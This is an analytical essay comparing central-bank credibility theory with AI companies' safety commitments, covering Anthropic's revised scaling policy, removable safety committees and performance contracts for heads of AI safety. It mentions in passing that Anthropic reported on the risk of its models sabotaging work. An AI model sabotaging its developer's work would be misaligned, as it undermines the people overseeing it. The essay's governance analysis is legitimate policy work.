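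Other, harsher critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that the company would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. They say Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from a firm promise, then later explained that the promise had never been so firm. Karnofsky accepts part of this, saying that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Several critics agree that the old policy was unworkable, and that admitting this early was better than breaking the promise on the day of a launch. But they think a company that benefits from an unworkable promise should lose some trust when it withdraws the promise.

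### Temptation, race, learning or bias

The critics are in effect describing time inconsistency, since supporters trusted the company and it then withdrew what they had relied on. Anthropic's own account supports them, because it shows the company foresaw that the promise could be hard to keep. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

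In the model, a developer whose plans are time-inconsistent wants to be bound before the launch. Anthropic now says it doesn't want to be bound. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations alone, and Karnofsky says he never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea. This suggests that the problem is a race between developers rather than time inconsistency, although a time-inconsistent developer that had already won people's trust would also have reason to say this.

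The promises that remain in the policy are also consistent with a race between developers. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to delay until it matches its competitors' safety, if it has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk. In both cases, delay should put it at less of a competitive disadvantage. A company that only wanted to escape its promises would have had little reason to make these, though it risks little by making them if the conditions never arise.

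In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for anyone else. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, it postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, from November to January, though headlines described a pause in releases. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly.

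This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company in a race can't risk holding back, unless the length of the delay matters, which it probably does. Karnofsky thought that protecting models from state-backed attackers might require a pause of years, which would set a company back much more than six weeks would. A company may be willing to bind itself to a delay of weeks but not to one of years.

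Amodei's proposals suggest something similar. According to Nolan, Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer the company thinks it could wait if its rivals had to wait too.

A law that binds only American companies may not be enough either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that estimate is right, the United States faces the same problem as a single company and needs an international agreement.

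Learning explains some of the changes in version 3.0 better than others. If tests can't show whether a model has crossed a line, it makes more sense to redraw the line than to drop the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could also wait. The most important thing Anthropic learned was that governments were not going to act as soon as it had hoped. This matters mainly because it left Anthropic's rivals free to continue, so it supports the race explanation.

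Smaller changes are harder for outsiders to explain. In May 2025, the month it first put the third level of safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic explains in the changelog of version 3.4 that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft was a less likely route. That argument is reasonable, but the timing was also convenient for Anthropic, because the requirement was just coming into force.

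The fourth explanation, biased judgement, differs from temptation because the people applying the promise intend to keep it, but lean towards the more convenient conclusion when the evidence is unclear. Karnofsky describes this pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one.

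This doesn't prove that the judgement was biased. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of sabotage by its models, and it published a report on that risk anyway. In May 2025 it had also adopted stronger safeguards without being sure it needed them. But outsiders have little way of checking a judgement that even Anthropic calls subjective.

Anthropic's remedy was to stop requiring itself to pause after a finding of danger. This gives its staff less reason to avoid the finding, but the finding also does less to protect the public. Another remedy is delegation, which would keep the required pause and let people who lose nothing by it decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

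The new policy hasn't removed the pressure either. The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, so much depends on how that term is defined. Anthropic revised the corresponding threshold in April and again in July. Under the July text, a model does not cross it if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. This may well be right, but Anthropic writes the definition, measures its own progress against it, and decides whether it is far enough ahead of its competitors for the promise to apply.

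The race best explains why the long pause was lost, and a safety authority inside Anthropic could not have preserved it for long, because the board would have faced the same competitors and had the same reasons to take the power back. An authority would be more useful for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and for enforcing delays of a few weeks. A developer can reasonably give up those decisions even in a race, and its own interest makes it a poor judge of them.

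## Appointing someone more cautious than the principal

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed to remedy the inflation bias by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. He showed that society can gain from such an appointment, but that the appointee can also be too cautious. Economists call this appointee a conservative central banker, in a sense unrelated to party politics.

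### The conservative banker in numbers

In the simple inflation game, the best appointee would be a fanatic. A banker who gave output no weight at all would always deliver zero inflation, wage-setters would expect it, and the loss would fall from 12 to 8. But in that game monetary policy has nothing useful to do. Rogoff's argument needs a reason to want a central bank that responds to events, so suppose that something unexpected, such as a jump in oil prices, hits the economy after firms and workers have agreed on wages:

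y = π − πe + ε

Here ε is the shock, which is zero on average and lowers output when it is negative. The banker sees it before choosing inflation. Society's loss is still π² + λ(y − k)², but the banker minimises π² + λb(y − k)², where λb is the banker's own weight on output. Taking πe and ε as given, the banker chooses

π = λb(πe + k − ε) / (1 + λb)

Wage-setters can't predict the shock, so they work out what the banker will do on average, which gives πe = λb·k. Substituting this into the banker's choice gives

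π = λb·k − λb·ε / (1 + λb)

The first term is the inflation bias, and the second is the banker's response to the shock. Both shrink as λb falls. Output is ε / (1 + λb), so a banker with a λb of 0.5 offsets a third of every shock, and one with a λb of zero offsets none.

Suppose again that λ is 0.5 and k is 4, and that the shocks have a variance of 16, so a typical one moves output by about 4%. The table compares the losses under three bankers with the loss under a perfect rule, which would specify in advance the best response to every shock. The losses are higher than in the earlier example because shocks now add to them.

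| Who or what decides | λb | Average inflation | Output after a shock of −4 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's own weight | 0.5 | 2% | −2.67% | 17.33 |
| Rogoff's banker | 0.19 | 0.75% | −3.37% | 14.63 |
| A banker who ignores output | 0 | 0% | −4% | 16 |
| A perfect rule | – | 0% | −2.67% | 13.33 |

The best λb is the one that minimises society's average loss:

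λb²k² + σ²(λ + λb²) / (1 + λb)² + λk²

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λb·k²(1 + λb)³ = σ²(λ − λb)

When λb is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, and when λb equals λ, the right side is zero and the left side is positive. The solution therefore lies between zero and λ, and with these numbers it is about 0.19.

A banker who puts the same weight on inflation as society does already responds to shocks in the best way, so making the banker slightly more cautious worsens that response very little while noticeably lowering average inflation. If the banker instead cares only about inflation, adding a little concern for output creates almost no inflation and noticeably improves the response to shocks.

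When shocks are larger, the best banker is less cautious. If a typical shock were 8% instead of 4%, the best λb would rise to about 0.32 and average inflation to about 1.3%. Once the variance exceeds 24, the fanatic does worse than a banker with society's own weight. In *Conservative central banks*, Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018) used Rogoff's model to calculate that a central banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society, but less averse than that in countries where output is more volatile.

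Few real central banks fit the model. González-Páramo names only the Bundesbank before 1998 as a relevant example. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds a rival solution in a suitably low inflation target, which, like a well-designed performance contract, can remove the bias without making output more variable. Herrendorf and Lockwood reply in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that a cautious appointee can still help if wage-setters know something about the coming shock when they sign contracts, because the bias then varies from one year to the next.

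Rogoff has since worried more about rigidity than about inflation. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), he criticises central banks for being dogmatic about inflation targets. He thinks the recession was deeper and longer partly because they were slow to set the targets aside during the 2008 financial crisis.

### What an over-cautious safety authority would cost

Applying this to AI is an inference, and it requires an equivalent of the shock. The closest is news about a launch's value or danger that arrives after recruits, rivals and lawmakers have relied on the company's promise. For instance, testers may discover that a new model is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. Attackers could exploit this ability, but the software's maintainers could also use it to fix the flaws.

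Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company develops five models and that releasing any one of them would cause the public an expected harm of 4. Four of the models would each bring a benefit of 2, and the fifth, which finds software flaws, would bring a benefit of 10. The company earns money from every launch, so it releases all five. The public loses 2 on each of the first four and gains 6 on the fifth, for a total of −2. An authority that counted harm at its true size would allow only the fifth, and the public would gain 6. An authority that counted harm at three times its true size would weigh 12 against 10 and block the fifth as well, leaving the public with 0.

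The over-cautious authority still does better than the company here. But if two of the five models were as useful as the fifth, releasing everything would bring the public 6 and blocking everything would still bring 0. As with the central banker, the right amount of caution depends on how often events make it harmful. Central banks have decades of data on how much output fluctuates, but nobody has comparable data on how often a dangerous model turns out to be badly needed.

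The comparison with Rogoff's banker is imperfect. His government has the same preferences as the public, so anyone more cautious than the government is also more cautious than the public. A company, by contrast, gains from a launch while other people bear much of the harm, so it probably gives that harm too little weight. An authority could therefore be much more cautious than the company and still only as cautious as the public would want. Extra caution up to that point doesn't make the public worse off. Caution beyond that point makes sense only if expecting it changes what people do beforehand, for example by persuading rivals to pay for their own safeguards.

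Launch decisions are also less gradual than interest rate decisions. A central banker who is slightly too cautious responds slightly too weakly to every shock. A slightly too cautious authority that can only approve or reject launches will still get most decisions right, but each mistake deprives the public of the whole value of a launch. Letting the authority set conditions makes its mistakes smaller. In the example, it could require that the fifth model go to software maintainers first, which would bring much of the benefit with less of the risk.

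It is also less clear what the authority should be cautious about. Inflation and lost output are separate terms in the central banker's loss function, whereas a delayed launch can lead to the same kind of harm as a hasty one. If maintainers don't get the model, attackers may find the flaws first by other means. An authority that gave extra weight to harm would count the harm from both delayed and hasty launches, but one that mainly wanted to avoid blame would count only the harm done with models it had approved, since the victims of an attack seldom learn that a delayed model could have prevented it. A mandate could correct for this by requiring the authority to estimate the harm a delay could cause each time it blocks a launch.

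Finally, the principal has to recognise a cautious person. Rogoff's 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, discusses the economist Matthew Canzoneri's objection that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff thinks rough knowledge is enough, and that people can get it from a candidate's choice of career, past statements and even friends. Candidates for an AI safety authority often have a public record too. But people who understand the newest models may have learned about them by working for a developer, and may hold its shares or hope to return.

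### Does delegation only move the problem?

Suppose the government appoints Rogoff's banker and wage-setters, trusting the arrangement, expect inflation of 0.75%. In a year without a shock, the government would prefer 1.58%, and overruling the banker would reduce its loss by about 1. After a shock of −4, it would prefer 2.92% to the banker's 1.38%, and overruling would reduce its loss by about 3.5. If the government can overrule the banker without penalty, it will. Wage-setters can foresee this, so they expect 2% inflation from the start and the appointment has no effect.

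McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, directed this objection at contracts between governments and central banks. If nothing can bind the central bank, nothing can bind the government and the central bank taken together either. The contracts therefore "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the promise. When Rogoff tried to publish his paper, referees similarly told him that an independent central bank was only a veil, which the government could strip away whenever convenient. Mervyn King (2004), then Governor of the Bank of England, agreed in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* that such solutions move the problem one step back, because a government can fire the banker, abandon the rule or rewrite the contract.

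McCallum also claimed in 1995 that a central bank doesn't have to give in to temptation just because nothing binds it. King sums this up as advice to "just do it", and objects that it doesn't explain why some countries manage this and others don't. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), McCallum defended independence as a protection against impatience, since lower interest rates raise output within two or three months but raise inflation only after a year or two. A similar argument could apply to AI, since a launch brings in revenue immediately and the harm may come much later. But an impatient principal can dismiss a patient delegate as easily as a cautious one.

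The Danish economist Henrik Jensen turned the objection into a model. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, treats delegation as a decision that the government can reverse at a price. Rotondi (2000), in a paper also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, restates the model, which has four steps:

1. The government delegates monetary policy and announces a penalty that the central banker will pay for inflation.
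2. Wage-setters form their expectations.
3. The government sets the actual penalty. If this differs from the announced one, the government bears a cost of φ times the square of the difference.
4. The central banker chooses inflation.

There are no shocks in this version. In the notation used here, inflation comes to

π = λk / (1 + φ(1 + λ)²)

If the government loses nothing by changing the penalty, φ is zero and inflation is 2%, the same as without delegation. Inflation is about 0.62% when φ is 1 and 0.2% when φ is 4, and it reaches zero only if φ is infinite. Delegation therefore helps only to the extent that the government loses something by undoing it.

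In the model, when φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 2.31, harsher than the 2 that would remove the bias completely, and then applies a penalty of 1.38. Wage-setters expect this reduction. The central banker stays in office throughout, but under weaker terms than announced. An AI company could similarly announce a strict safety committee and then narrow what the committee may review.

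Jensen also found that costly delegation can make things worse when a government cares about its reputation. Suppose people respond to a broken promise by expecting the discretionary outcome for one year. Without delegation, the government in the example keeps its promise if it values next year's losses at least 67% as highly as this year's. With delegation and φ at 1, the threshold rises to 87%, because the punishment is milder when people expect 0.62% inflation after a broken promise instead of 2%.

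Rotondi replies that Jensen ignores the central banker's reputation. A banker known for hitting an announced target gives wage-setters a reason to expect low inflation, which makes interfering less attractive to the government. The cost of undoing the delegation then has to be fairly high, but it does not have to be infinite. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* reaches a similarly favourable result for impatient governments, finding that delegation can bring inflation down to zero in some economies where the government could not do so alone.

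Delegation can still work despite this objection, but how hard it is to remove the appointee matters as much as who is appointed. In practice, removal is hard mainly because it takes time, attracts publicity, faces legal limits and requires other people's consent.

### What makes delegation costly to undo

Delay works the same way as Kydland and Prescott's two-year wait before new rules take effect. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom both Rotondi and King cite, argue that a promise can be believable if ending the arrangement takes longer than existing wage agreements last. Rogoff made the same reply to the veil objection in 1986. Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's charter, but only after committee hearings and debate, and by then workers and firms will have taken the change into account. A series of short commitments can therefore be enough to make a promise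 believable.

Publicity matters because outsiders often can't tell whether a policymaker has given in to temptation. Some economists have argued that delegation improves credibility if people can at least see its terms, since a government must then break its promise openly. Jensen replied that these models assume the openness that makes delegation credible. Rotondi reports a related point from Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff, that a government could secretly compensate the central banker for allowing more inflation.

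González-Páramo's examples show that politicians can interfere with central banks much more easily in some countries than in others. In Britain, Liz Truss's 2022 programme included a review of the Bank of England's charter that would have given the government a say over interest rates. She had to withdraw the idea by September. In Turkey, President Erdogan issued a decree in July 2018 giving himself the power to appoint the central bank's governor. He dismissed one governor a year later and two more by March 2021, the last for raising interest rates. He did this openly, so publicity was evidently not enough to prevent interference.

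The law can make removal slower and riskier, but King thinks there is a limit to how far a society can bind itself. Two people can make a binding contract because an outside court can enforce it, but a whole society has no such outside enforcer. King gives the example of the European Union's rules on government deficits. In late 2003, the member states' finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, although it was a key part of a pact they had all accepted. The ministers responsible for applying the rule belonged to the governments it was meant to restrain. King still thinks it is useful to put an institution's status and purpose into law, because this can make its powers harder to take back.

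Requiring several parties to agree before a delegation can be changed may be its strongest protection. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo answer McCallum directly by showing that political institutions can slow down the renegotiation of a delegation contract, make it less rewarding or prevent it altogether. Keefer and Stasavage (1998), in *When does delegation improve credibility?*, argue that checks and balances prevent any single actor from overriding a central bank. They expected delegation to add most credibility in countries with such checks, especially where politics is polarised, and data from rich and poor countries supported this. They later argue, in *The limits of delegation*, that the effect also depends on who controls the agenda.

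Polarisation helps protect a central bank's decisions from being reversed. Rogoff observed in 1986 that if a legislature were unanimous about reversing a decision, nobody would use their right to stall. He therefore thought the theory had to include the conflicts of interest that inflation creates, such as the one between debtors, who gain from it, and creditors, who lose.

### A board that can disband its own safety committee

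Suppose a company's board sets up a safety committee that can block launches, but the board can still disband it by majority vote. In the earlier example, the company loses 6 by holding a model back and avoids 2 of harm, so disbanding the committee just before a launch is worth 4. If the company would lose less than that by disbanding it, McCallum's argument applies, and supporters should trust the company no more than if the committee did not exist.

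How much the board must lose by disbanding the committee, if the committee is to survive, depends on how tempted the board is to disband it. If the board would lose 5, the committee survives as long as the loss from holding back is no more than 7. The company would like to bind itself whenever the loss from holding back is less than 12, because the trust it receives is worth 10. For that commitment to be believable across the whole range, the board would have to lose 10 by disbanding the committee, as much as the trust is worth. If a rival's launch raises the loss from holding back to 15, the board gains 13 by disbanding the committee, so even a loss of 10 will not deter it.

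A notice period seems the easiest way to make disbanding the committee harder. If the board must wait 90 days to do so, and the committee wants a six-week delay, disbanding it won't bring the launch forward. If the committee wants a two-year pause, the same notice period would achieve very little. The board might also give notice long before each launch as a precaution, though this would at least warn the committee's supporters that the board was considering this step. The notice period would also have to cover changes to the committee's powers and membership, or the board could immediately appoint three friendly members.

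Publicity is harder to arrange, because a board can get around its committee in ways that are less visible than dismissal. A company can publish the committee's charter and promise to announce any dismissal, but the board could still cut the committee's staff, show it test results too late, or describe a wide release as a limited trial that needs no approval. These methods correspond to the weakened penalty in Jensen's model. A committee can resist some of them if it has its own budget and the right to see test results as soon as they exist.

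A company has an advantage over King's society because an outside court can enforce its promises. It could promise a third party, such as a major customer or a charitable trust, that it will not launch without the committee's consent, and give that party the right to sue. A contract with the committee alone would be weaker, since the company could pay the members to release it. Even with a good contract, a court may not rule before the launch, and damages paid afterwards don't bring back a model that thieves have already copied.

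A board is less likely than a legislature to contain people who want to object. Its members may disagree about safety, but if they all own shares in the company, an early launch makes them all richer, and the majority can outvote a director who objects. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not help much if every director had the same interest. Requiring the consent of someone who gains nothing from the launch, such as a regulator or a trustee without shares, would help more.

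The economist Thomas Palley doubts that self-interested principals would accept such limits. He asks why a selfish politician would appoint a conservative central banker, since making the appointment would show that it was unnecessary. He concludes that politicians grant independence for partisan reasons, and that independent central banks fight inflation harder because they side with the owners of capital. In the AI example, though, even a purely selfish developer can gain from being bound, which answers his question.

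But his suspicion is still useful. If supporters can't tell whether a committee is hard to remove, a selfish developer will choose one that is easy to remove, gain the same trust, and disband it when it stands in the way of a launch. Supporters therefore need to know how a committee's members can lose their jobs or their powers, and who has to agree. A cautious chair should reassure them only if it is also hard to remove the members or take away their powers.

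## Performance contracts for governors and for heads of AI safety

A government that can't find a suitably cautious central banker can instead give an ordinary one a reason to be cautious. Walsh (1995) showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* that if the banker's reward depends on inflation in the right way, the inflation bias disappears and the banker still responds to shocks as well as possible. Rogoff's cautious banker also lowers inflation, but responds less to shocks than society would like.

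### A charge for every point of inflation

Suppose the banker has the same preferences as society but must pay a charge, t, for each percentage point of inflation. In the game with shocks, the banker minimises

π² + λ(y − k)² + tπ

and, taking πe and ε as given, chooses

π = (λ(πe + k − ε) − t/2) / (1 + λ)

Wage-setters again expect average inflation, which is now λk − t/2. A charge of 2λk per point of inflation makes this zero. With λ at 0.5 and k at 4, the charge is 4. The penalty of 2 in Jensen's model is equivalent, because that model halves every loss. After a shock of −4, the banker allows 1.33% inflation and output falls by 2.67%, as under the perfect rule. Society's average loss is 13.33, compared with 14.63 under the best cautious banker.

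When people expect zero inflation, the banker gains 4 per point from a small inflation surprise, and the charge exactly offsets that gain. The charge is the same for every point, so it lowers inflation by the same amount whatever the shock. Rogoff's banker behaves as if the charge rose with each further point, so the restraint is strongest when a large shock calls for more inflation.

The government has to know how strong the temptation is. If k rises to 6, the charge must also rise to 6, and a government that leaves it at 4 will get average inflation of 1%. The banker must also care about output. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, stresses that a contract based on inflation alone gives the best result only if the banker weighs inflation against output as society does. A banker who cared only about inflation would ignore every shock, whatever the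 charge.

Persson and Tabellini extended Walsh's result in 1993, and Svensson found that an inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's contract. Suppose society wants zero inflation and the government tells the bank to aim for −2%. The bank's loss from inflation is then (π + 2)², or π² + 4π + 4. The 4π is Walsh's charge, and the final 4 doesn't affect any decision. The bank still wants extra output, so it overshoots its target by 2 points and delivers zero inflation on average. If society preferred 2%, the target should be 0%. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson acknowledges that banks may exceed such targets on average and that people may not fully believe them, but he considers them much easier to implement than contracts.

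### New Zealand's contract with its Governor

New Zealand came closest to trying a contract of this kind. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 made price stability the only objective of monetary policy. It also gave all the Bank's powers to the Governor personally, as the blog Croaking Cassandra (2015) explains. The Governor and the finance minister had to publish a Policy Targets Agreement that defined price stability, at first as inflation between 0 and 2%. The government could override it, but only in public. The Governor could lose the job for "inadequate performance".

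Donald Brash, Governor from 1988 to 2002, was surprised that the agreement would be with him and not with the Bank. In *Inflation targeting 14 years on* (Brash, 2002), he recalls the minister explaining that the government couldn't fire the whole Bank, or realistically even its board, "but we sure as hell can fire you!"

Walsh describes the agreement as an employment contract. It relied on dismissal instead of a charge. In a simple model, dismissal can work equally well if the government fires any banker who lets inflation exceed a critical value. The threat is believable because the government can replace the banker and wants the next one to keep inflation low, even though it might welcome the extra output from surprise inflation and be reluctant to punish anyone.

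Tying the Governor's pay to inflation would have been hard to defend in public. According to *The Role of Monetary Policy* (Brash, 1994), unemployment peaked at 10.9% in September 1991. Brash brought inflation within the target that year, two years ahead of the deadline, so a pay contract would have rewarded him when unemployment was at its worst. In a March 1994 poll, 62% of respondents wanted the Bank to aim to reduce unemployment too. Paying central bankers by results still has supporters, including Bholat, who argues for it in *Time to pay policy-makers based on their performance* in response to missed inflation targets.

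It's unclear how much the contract did to make low inflation believable. In surveys that Walsh reviews, expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen. A test by Svensson indicates that the target wasn't credible until mid-1992, when inflation had already been within the target for more than six months. But Hutchison found that after the Act, the public's expectations moved closer to the Bank's forecasts.

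Brash offers more direct evidence. In late 1990 Ken Douglas, head of the Council of Trade Unions, wrote that the Bank's aim was too narrow, but that unions would have to moderate their wage demands as long as the Bank pursued it. He then campaigned for moderate settlements, as the model predicts a wage-setter would. But a study by Guy Debelle suggests that reducing inflation did about as much economic harm in New Zealand as in Australia, which had no inflation target at the time. Brash doubts the comparison is fair, because inflation had been worse in New Zealand and people there probably had more reason to expect it to continue.

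### What happened when inflation left the band

The agreement excused the Governor for certain price rises outside his control, such as those caused by taxes or a jump in oil prices. From late 1990 the Bank calculated "underlying inflation", which left these out, and the government judged Brash on that figure. The Bank's own staff therefore calculated the figure that could get their Governor dismissed. In early 1995 the Bank forecast that consumer price inflation would exceed 3% but that underlying inflation would peak at 1.9%, just inside the band. Walsh saw this as a sign that the Bank could get around the Act's careful arrangements for accountability. McDermott and Williams (2018), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, write that the Bank found it increasingly hard to decide what to exclude and was open to accusations of manipulating the figure, though it received few.

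Underlying inflation, the Bank's own measure, rose above the band to 2.2% in the year to June 1995, partly because bad weather had raised the price of fruit and vegetables. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Annual Report 1997* (1997) gives 2.3% for the year to September 1996 and 2.4% for the year to December. Brash kept his job. After the 1996 election, a new coalition government widened the band to 0–3%.

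The breach was small, and by then Brash and his colleagues had concluded that keeping inflation within such a narrow band would cause undesirably large swings in the rest of the economy. A rule that automatically dismissed the Governor when inflation reached 2.1% would have punished him partly for a rise in vegetable prices. But if the government can excuse a breach, it decides whether to penalise the Governor, and it may be most forgiving when the extra inflation suits it.

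In *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (Brash, 2008), however, Brash recalls that monetary policy was very tight in 1996 as the governing National Party, for which he had once stood as a candidate, prepared for an election. He says he was never tempted to help the party, and that the Act would have stopped him if he had been. To cut interest rates, he would have had to publish a forecast that justified the cut and convinced the Bank's economists and scores of outside analysts. If they had suspected a political motive, investors would have pulled money out of the country and interest rates would probably have risen. In 1994 he had called the threat of dismissal an important discipline, but in this account the main constraint is having to publish the forecast.

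Denying reappointment may be a more realistic penalty than dismissal. Croaking Cassandra's *Thinking about the MPC* opposes non-renewable terms because policymakers are most likely to face consequences for poor performance when they are up for reappointment. The ECB's non-renewable terms remove this penalty, and Walsh criticised them for that reason in 1995.

A principal can also pressure an official in ways that no performance contract covers. RNZ (2025) reported that Adrian Orr's abrupt resignation as Governor in March 2025 followed disagreements over the Bank's funding and concerns raised by board members.

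### What a safety contract could measure

We can only infer whether a company could write a similar contract for its head of AI safety. AI safety has no number similar to inflation, which suits a contract because a statistics office outside the central bank measures consumer prices, the results are public, and the Governor's decisions affect them. Even so, New Zealand's Governor ended up being judged on a figure from his own staff.

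The obvious substitute is a count of incidents, such as cyberattacks carried out with a model's help. Serious incidents are rare, so in most years a careless head of safety would earn the same bonus as a careful one. Minor incidents are common enough to count, but the safety team usually has to find and classify them. A bonus for low numbers would reward the team for not looking hard, or for excluding attacks on the grounds that the attacker could have managed without the model.

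An outside auditor can look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But if the head of safety chooses the auditor and sets the scope, a clean report may only mean that the audit was narrow. It would be better for a regulator or the board's independent members to choose the auditor, and for the contract to reward the head of safety for fixing problems by a deadline rather than for having few. The team might still fix the easy problems first, so the auditor would also need to rank the problems by seriousness.

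Forecasts are more promising because central banks face a similar delay. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, notes that an interest rate decision takes about one and a half to two years to affect inflation, and by then other events have affected it too. He proposes judging the bank by its forecast. If the bank's forecast for two years ahead equals the target, its current policy is right, and outsiders can check its reasoning without waiting. A head of AI safety could similarly publish, before each launch, the probability that outside testers will break the model's safeguards within 90 days. The company could score the forecast after the 90 days.

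A standard method scores a forecast by the square of its error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of a 10% chance that the safeguards will fail scores 0.81 if they fail and 0.01 if they hold. On average, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, and misreporting raises their expected score by the square of the difference between the reported and the true probability. Suppose the contract costs the head of safety $1 million times the score. Reporting 1% when the true risk is 10% would then cost an average of only (0.10 − 0.01)² × $1 million, or $8,100. Reporting 0.1% when the true risk is 1% would cost $81. The contract therefore gives the least incentive to report honestly on rare disasters, where understating the risk would do the most harm.

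Some forecasts also can't be scored. If the company holds a model back because of a pessimistic forecast, nobody finds out whether its safeguards would have failed in public use. Scored forecasts would work best for frequent events that the company can observe whether or not it releases the model, such as independent testers getting past the safeguards in a pre-launch trial.

It's easier to check whether the head of safety followed the agreed procedure, such as completing the required tests and giving the board the results at least two weeks before the launch. Following a procedure doesn't depend on luck, so a head of safety who did everything properly wouldn't lose money because of an unforeseeable attack. But a team can complete every required test and still avoid other tests that are more likely to reveal a problem. A contract could sensibly penalise skipping a step, but a large bonus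 for completing the list would reward box-ticking.

### Rewarding only what can be counted

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991. If an employer rewards only the measurable parts of a job, the employee will shift effort away from the rest, so a strong bonus can be worse than none.

Suppose a safety team divides 40 hours a week between running standard tests, which the company can count, and looking for dangers nobody has thought of, which it can't. Each activity makes the other more useful, so the value of the team's work is the hours spent on tests multiplied by the hours spent searching. A conscientious team on a fixed salary would spend 20 hours on each, for a value of 400. If a bonus for completed tests led the team to spend 30 hours on tests and 10 on the search, the value would fall to 300. A bonus large enough to end the search would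 reduce the value to zero, even though the team would be completing the most tests.

Walsh draws on later work by Holmström and Milgrom to reach a similar conclusion about central banks. Over the long run, prices are a good measure of performance, so strong incentives make sense. In the short run, a central bank has to balance several goals and its performance is hard to measure, so weak incentives are better, perhaps combined with limits on its freedom. AI safety looks more like the short-run case, which suggests a mostly fixed salary and a few required procedures.

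The head of safety shouldn't choose the measure alone either. Walsh shows that a cautious central banker allowed to choose the measure would make inflation the sole objective, however much society cares about unemployment. By Rogoff's logic, the banker would gain by handing the job to someone even more cautious. A head of AI safety with the same freedom might count the harm from launches but not the harm from delays. The company's executives would be tempted to do the opposite, so someone not involved in the launch decision should at least have to approve the measure.

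### Shares pull the other way

A head of safety who owns company shares already has a performance contract, but it rewards whatever raises the share price. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to reduce harms from its technology, including those to cybersecurity and users' mental health. Fortune (2025) reported that the salary was $555,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's listing, *Head of Preparedness*, described the equity as "generous" and mentioned performance-related bonuses for eligible employees. The effect of such a bonus would depend on what OpenAI counted as performance.

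Suppose a head of safety holds shares worth $3 million (an invented figure) and an early launch would raise the share price by 5%. Approving the launch would earn the head $150,000, over 18 times the average cost of reporting a 10% risk as 1% in the forecasting example. In Walsh's terms, the shares are a charge with the wrong sign, because they reward approval. A safety contract would have to offset that reward before it could make the head more cautious.

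Paying executives in shares does encourage some caution, because an accident could make the share price fall. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay in November 2026. But the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for. In the earlier launch example, an executive paid in shares would have a financial reason to care about the 2 of harm to the company, but not about the 20 that could fall on others.

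A company could bar its head of safety from owning shares, but someone promoted from within may already have years' worth of them. The company could buy these back at a price fixed before the appointment and pay a higher salary instead. Fixed pay directly rewards neither launching nor caution, so the decision depends on the person's judgement. Like Rogoff's government, the company then has the problem of recognising someone with suitable preferences.

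Deferred pay allows time for problems to appear. The company could hold back part of each year's salary for, say, five years and cancel it if an investigation found that the head of safety had concealed a risk. It should hold the money in cash or government bonds, since company shares would continue to reward the head of safety for launches during those five years. A clawback, which requires employees to return money already paid, has a similar purpose but is harder to enforce because they may have spent the money or may contest the claim in court.

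Both penalties have an upper limit. An employee with $1 million at stake loses the same $1 million whether a concealed risk leads to a moderate loss or a catastrophe. If the company cancelled pay after any accident, even one nobody could have foreseen, the head of safety could protect the money by blocking every doubtful launch. Limiting the penalty to concealment or skipped procedures avoids this, but leaves honest bad judgement unpenalised.

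None of these arrangements helps a head of safety who wants to refuse a launch but expects to be fired for it. A company could help by promising a large severance payment to any head of safety it dismisses within a year of a refusal, which would also make dismissal more expensive. The payment has to cover more than salary. If dismissal would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares, a year's pay at OpenAI's advertised rate would replace less than a fifth of the loss.

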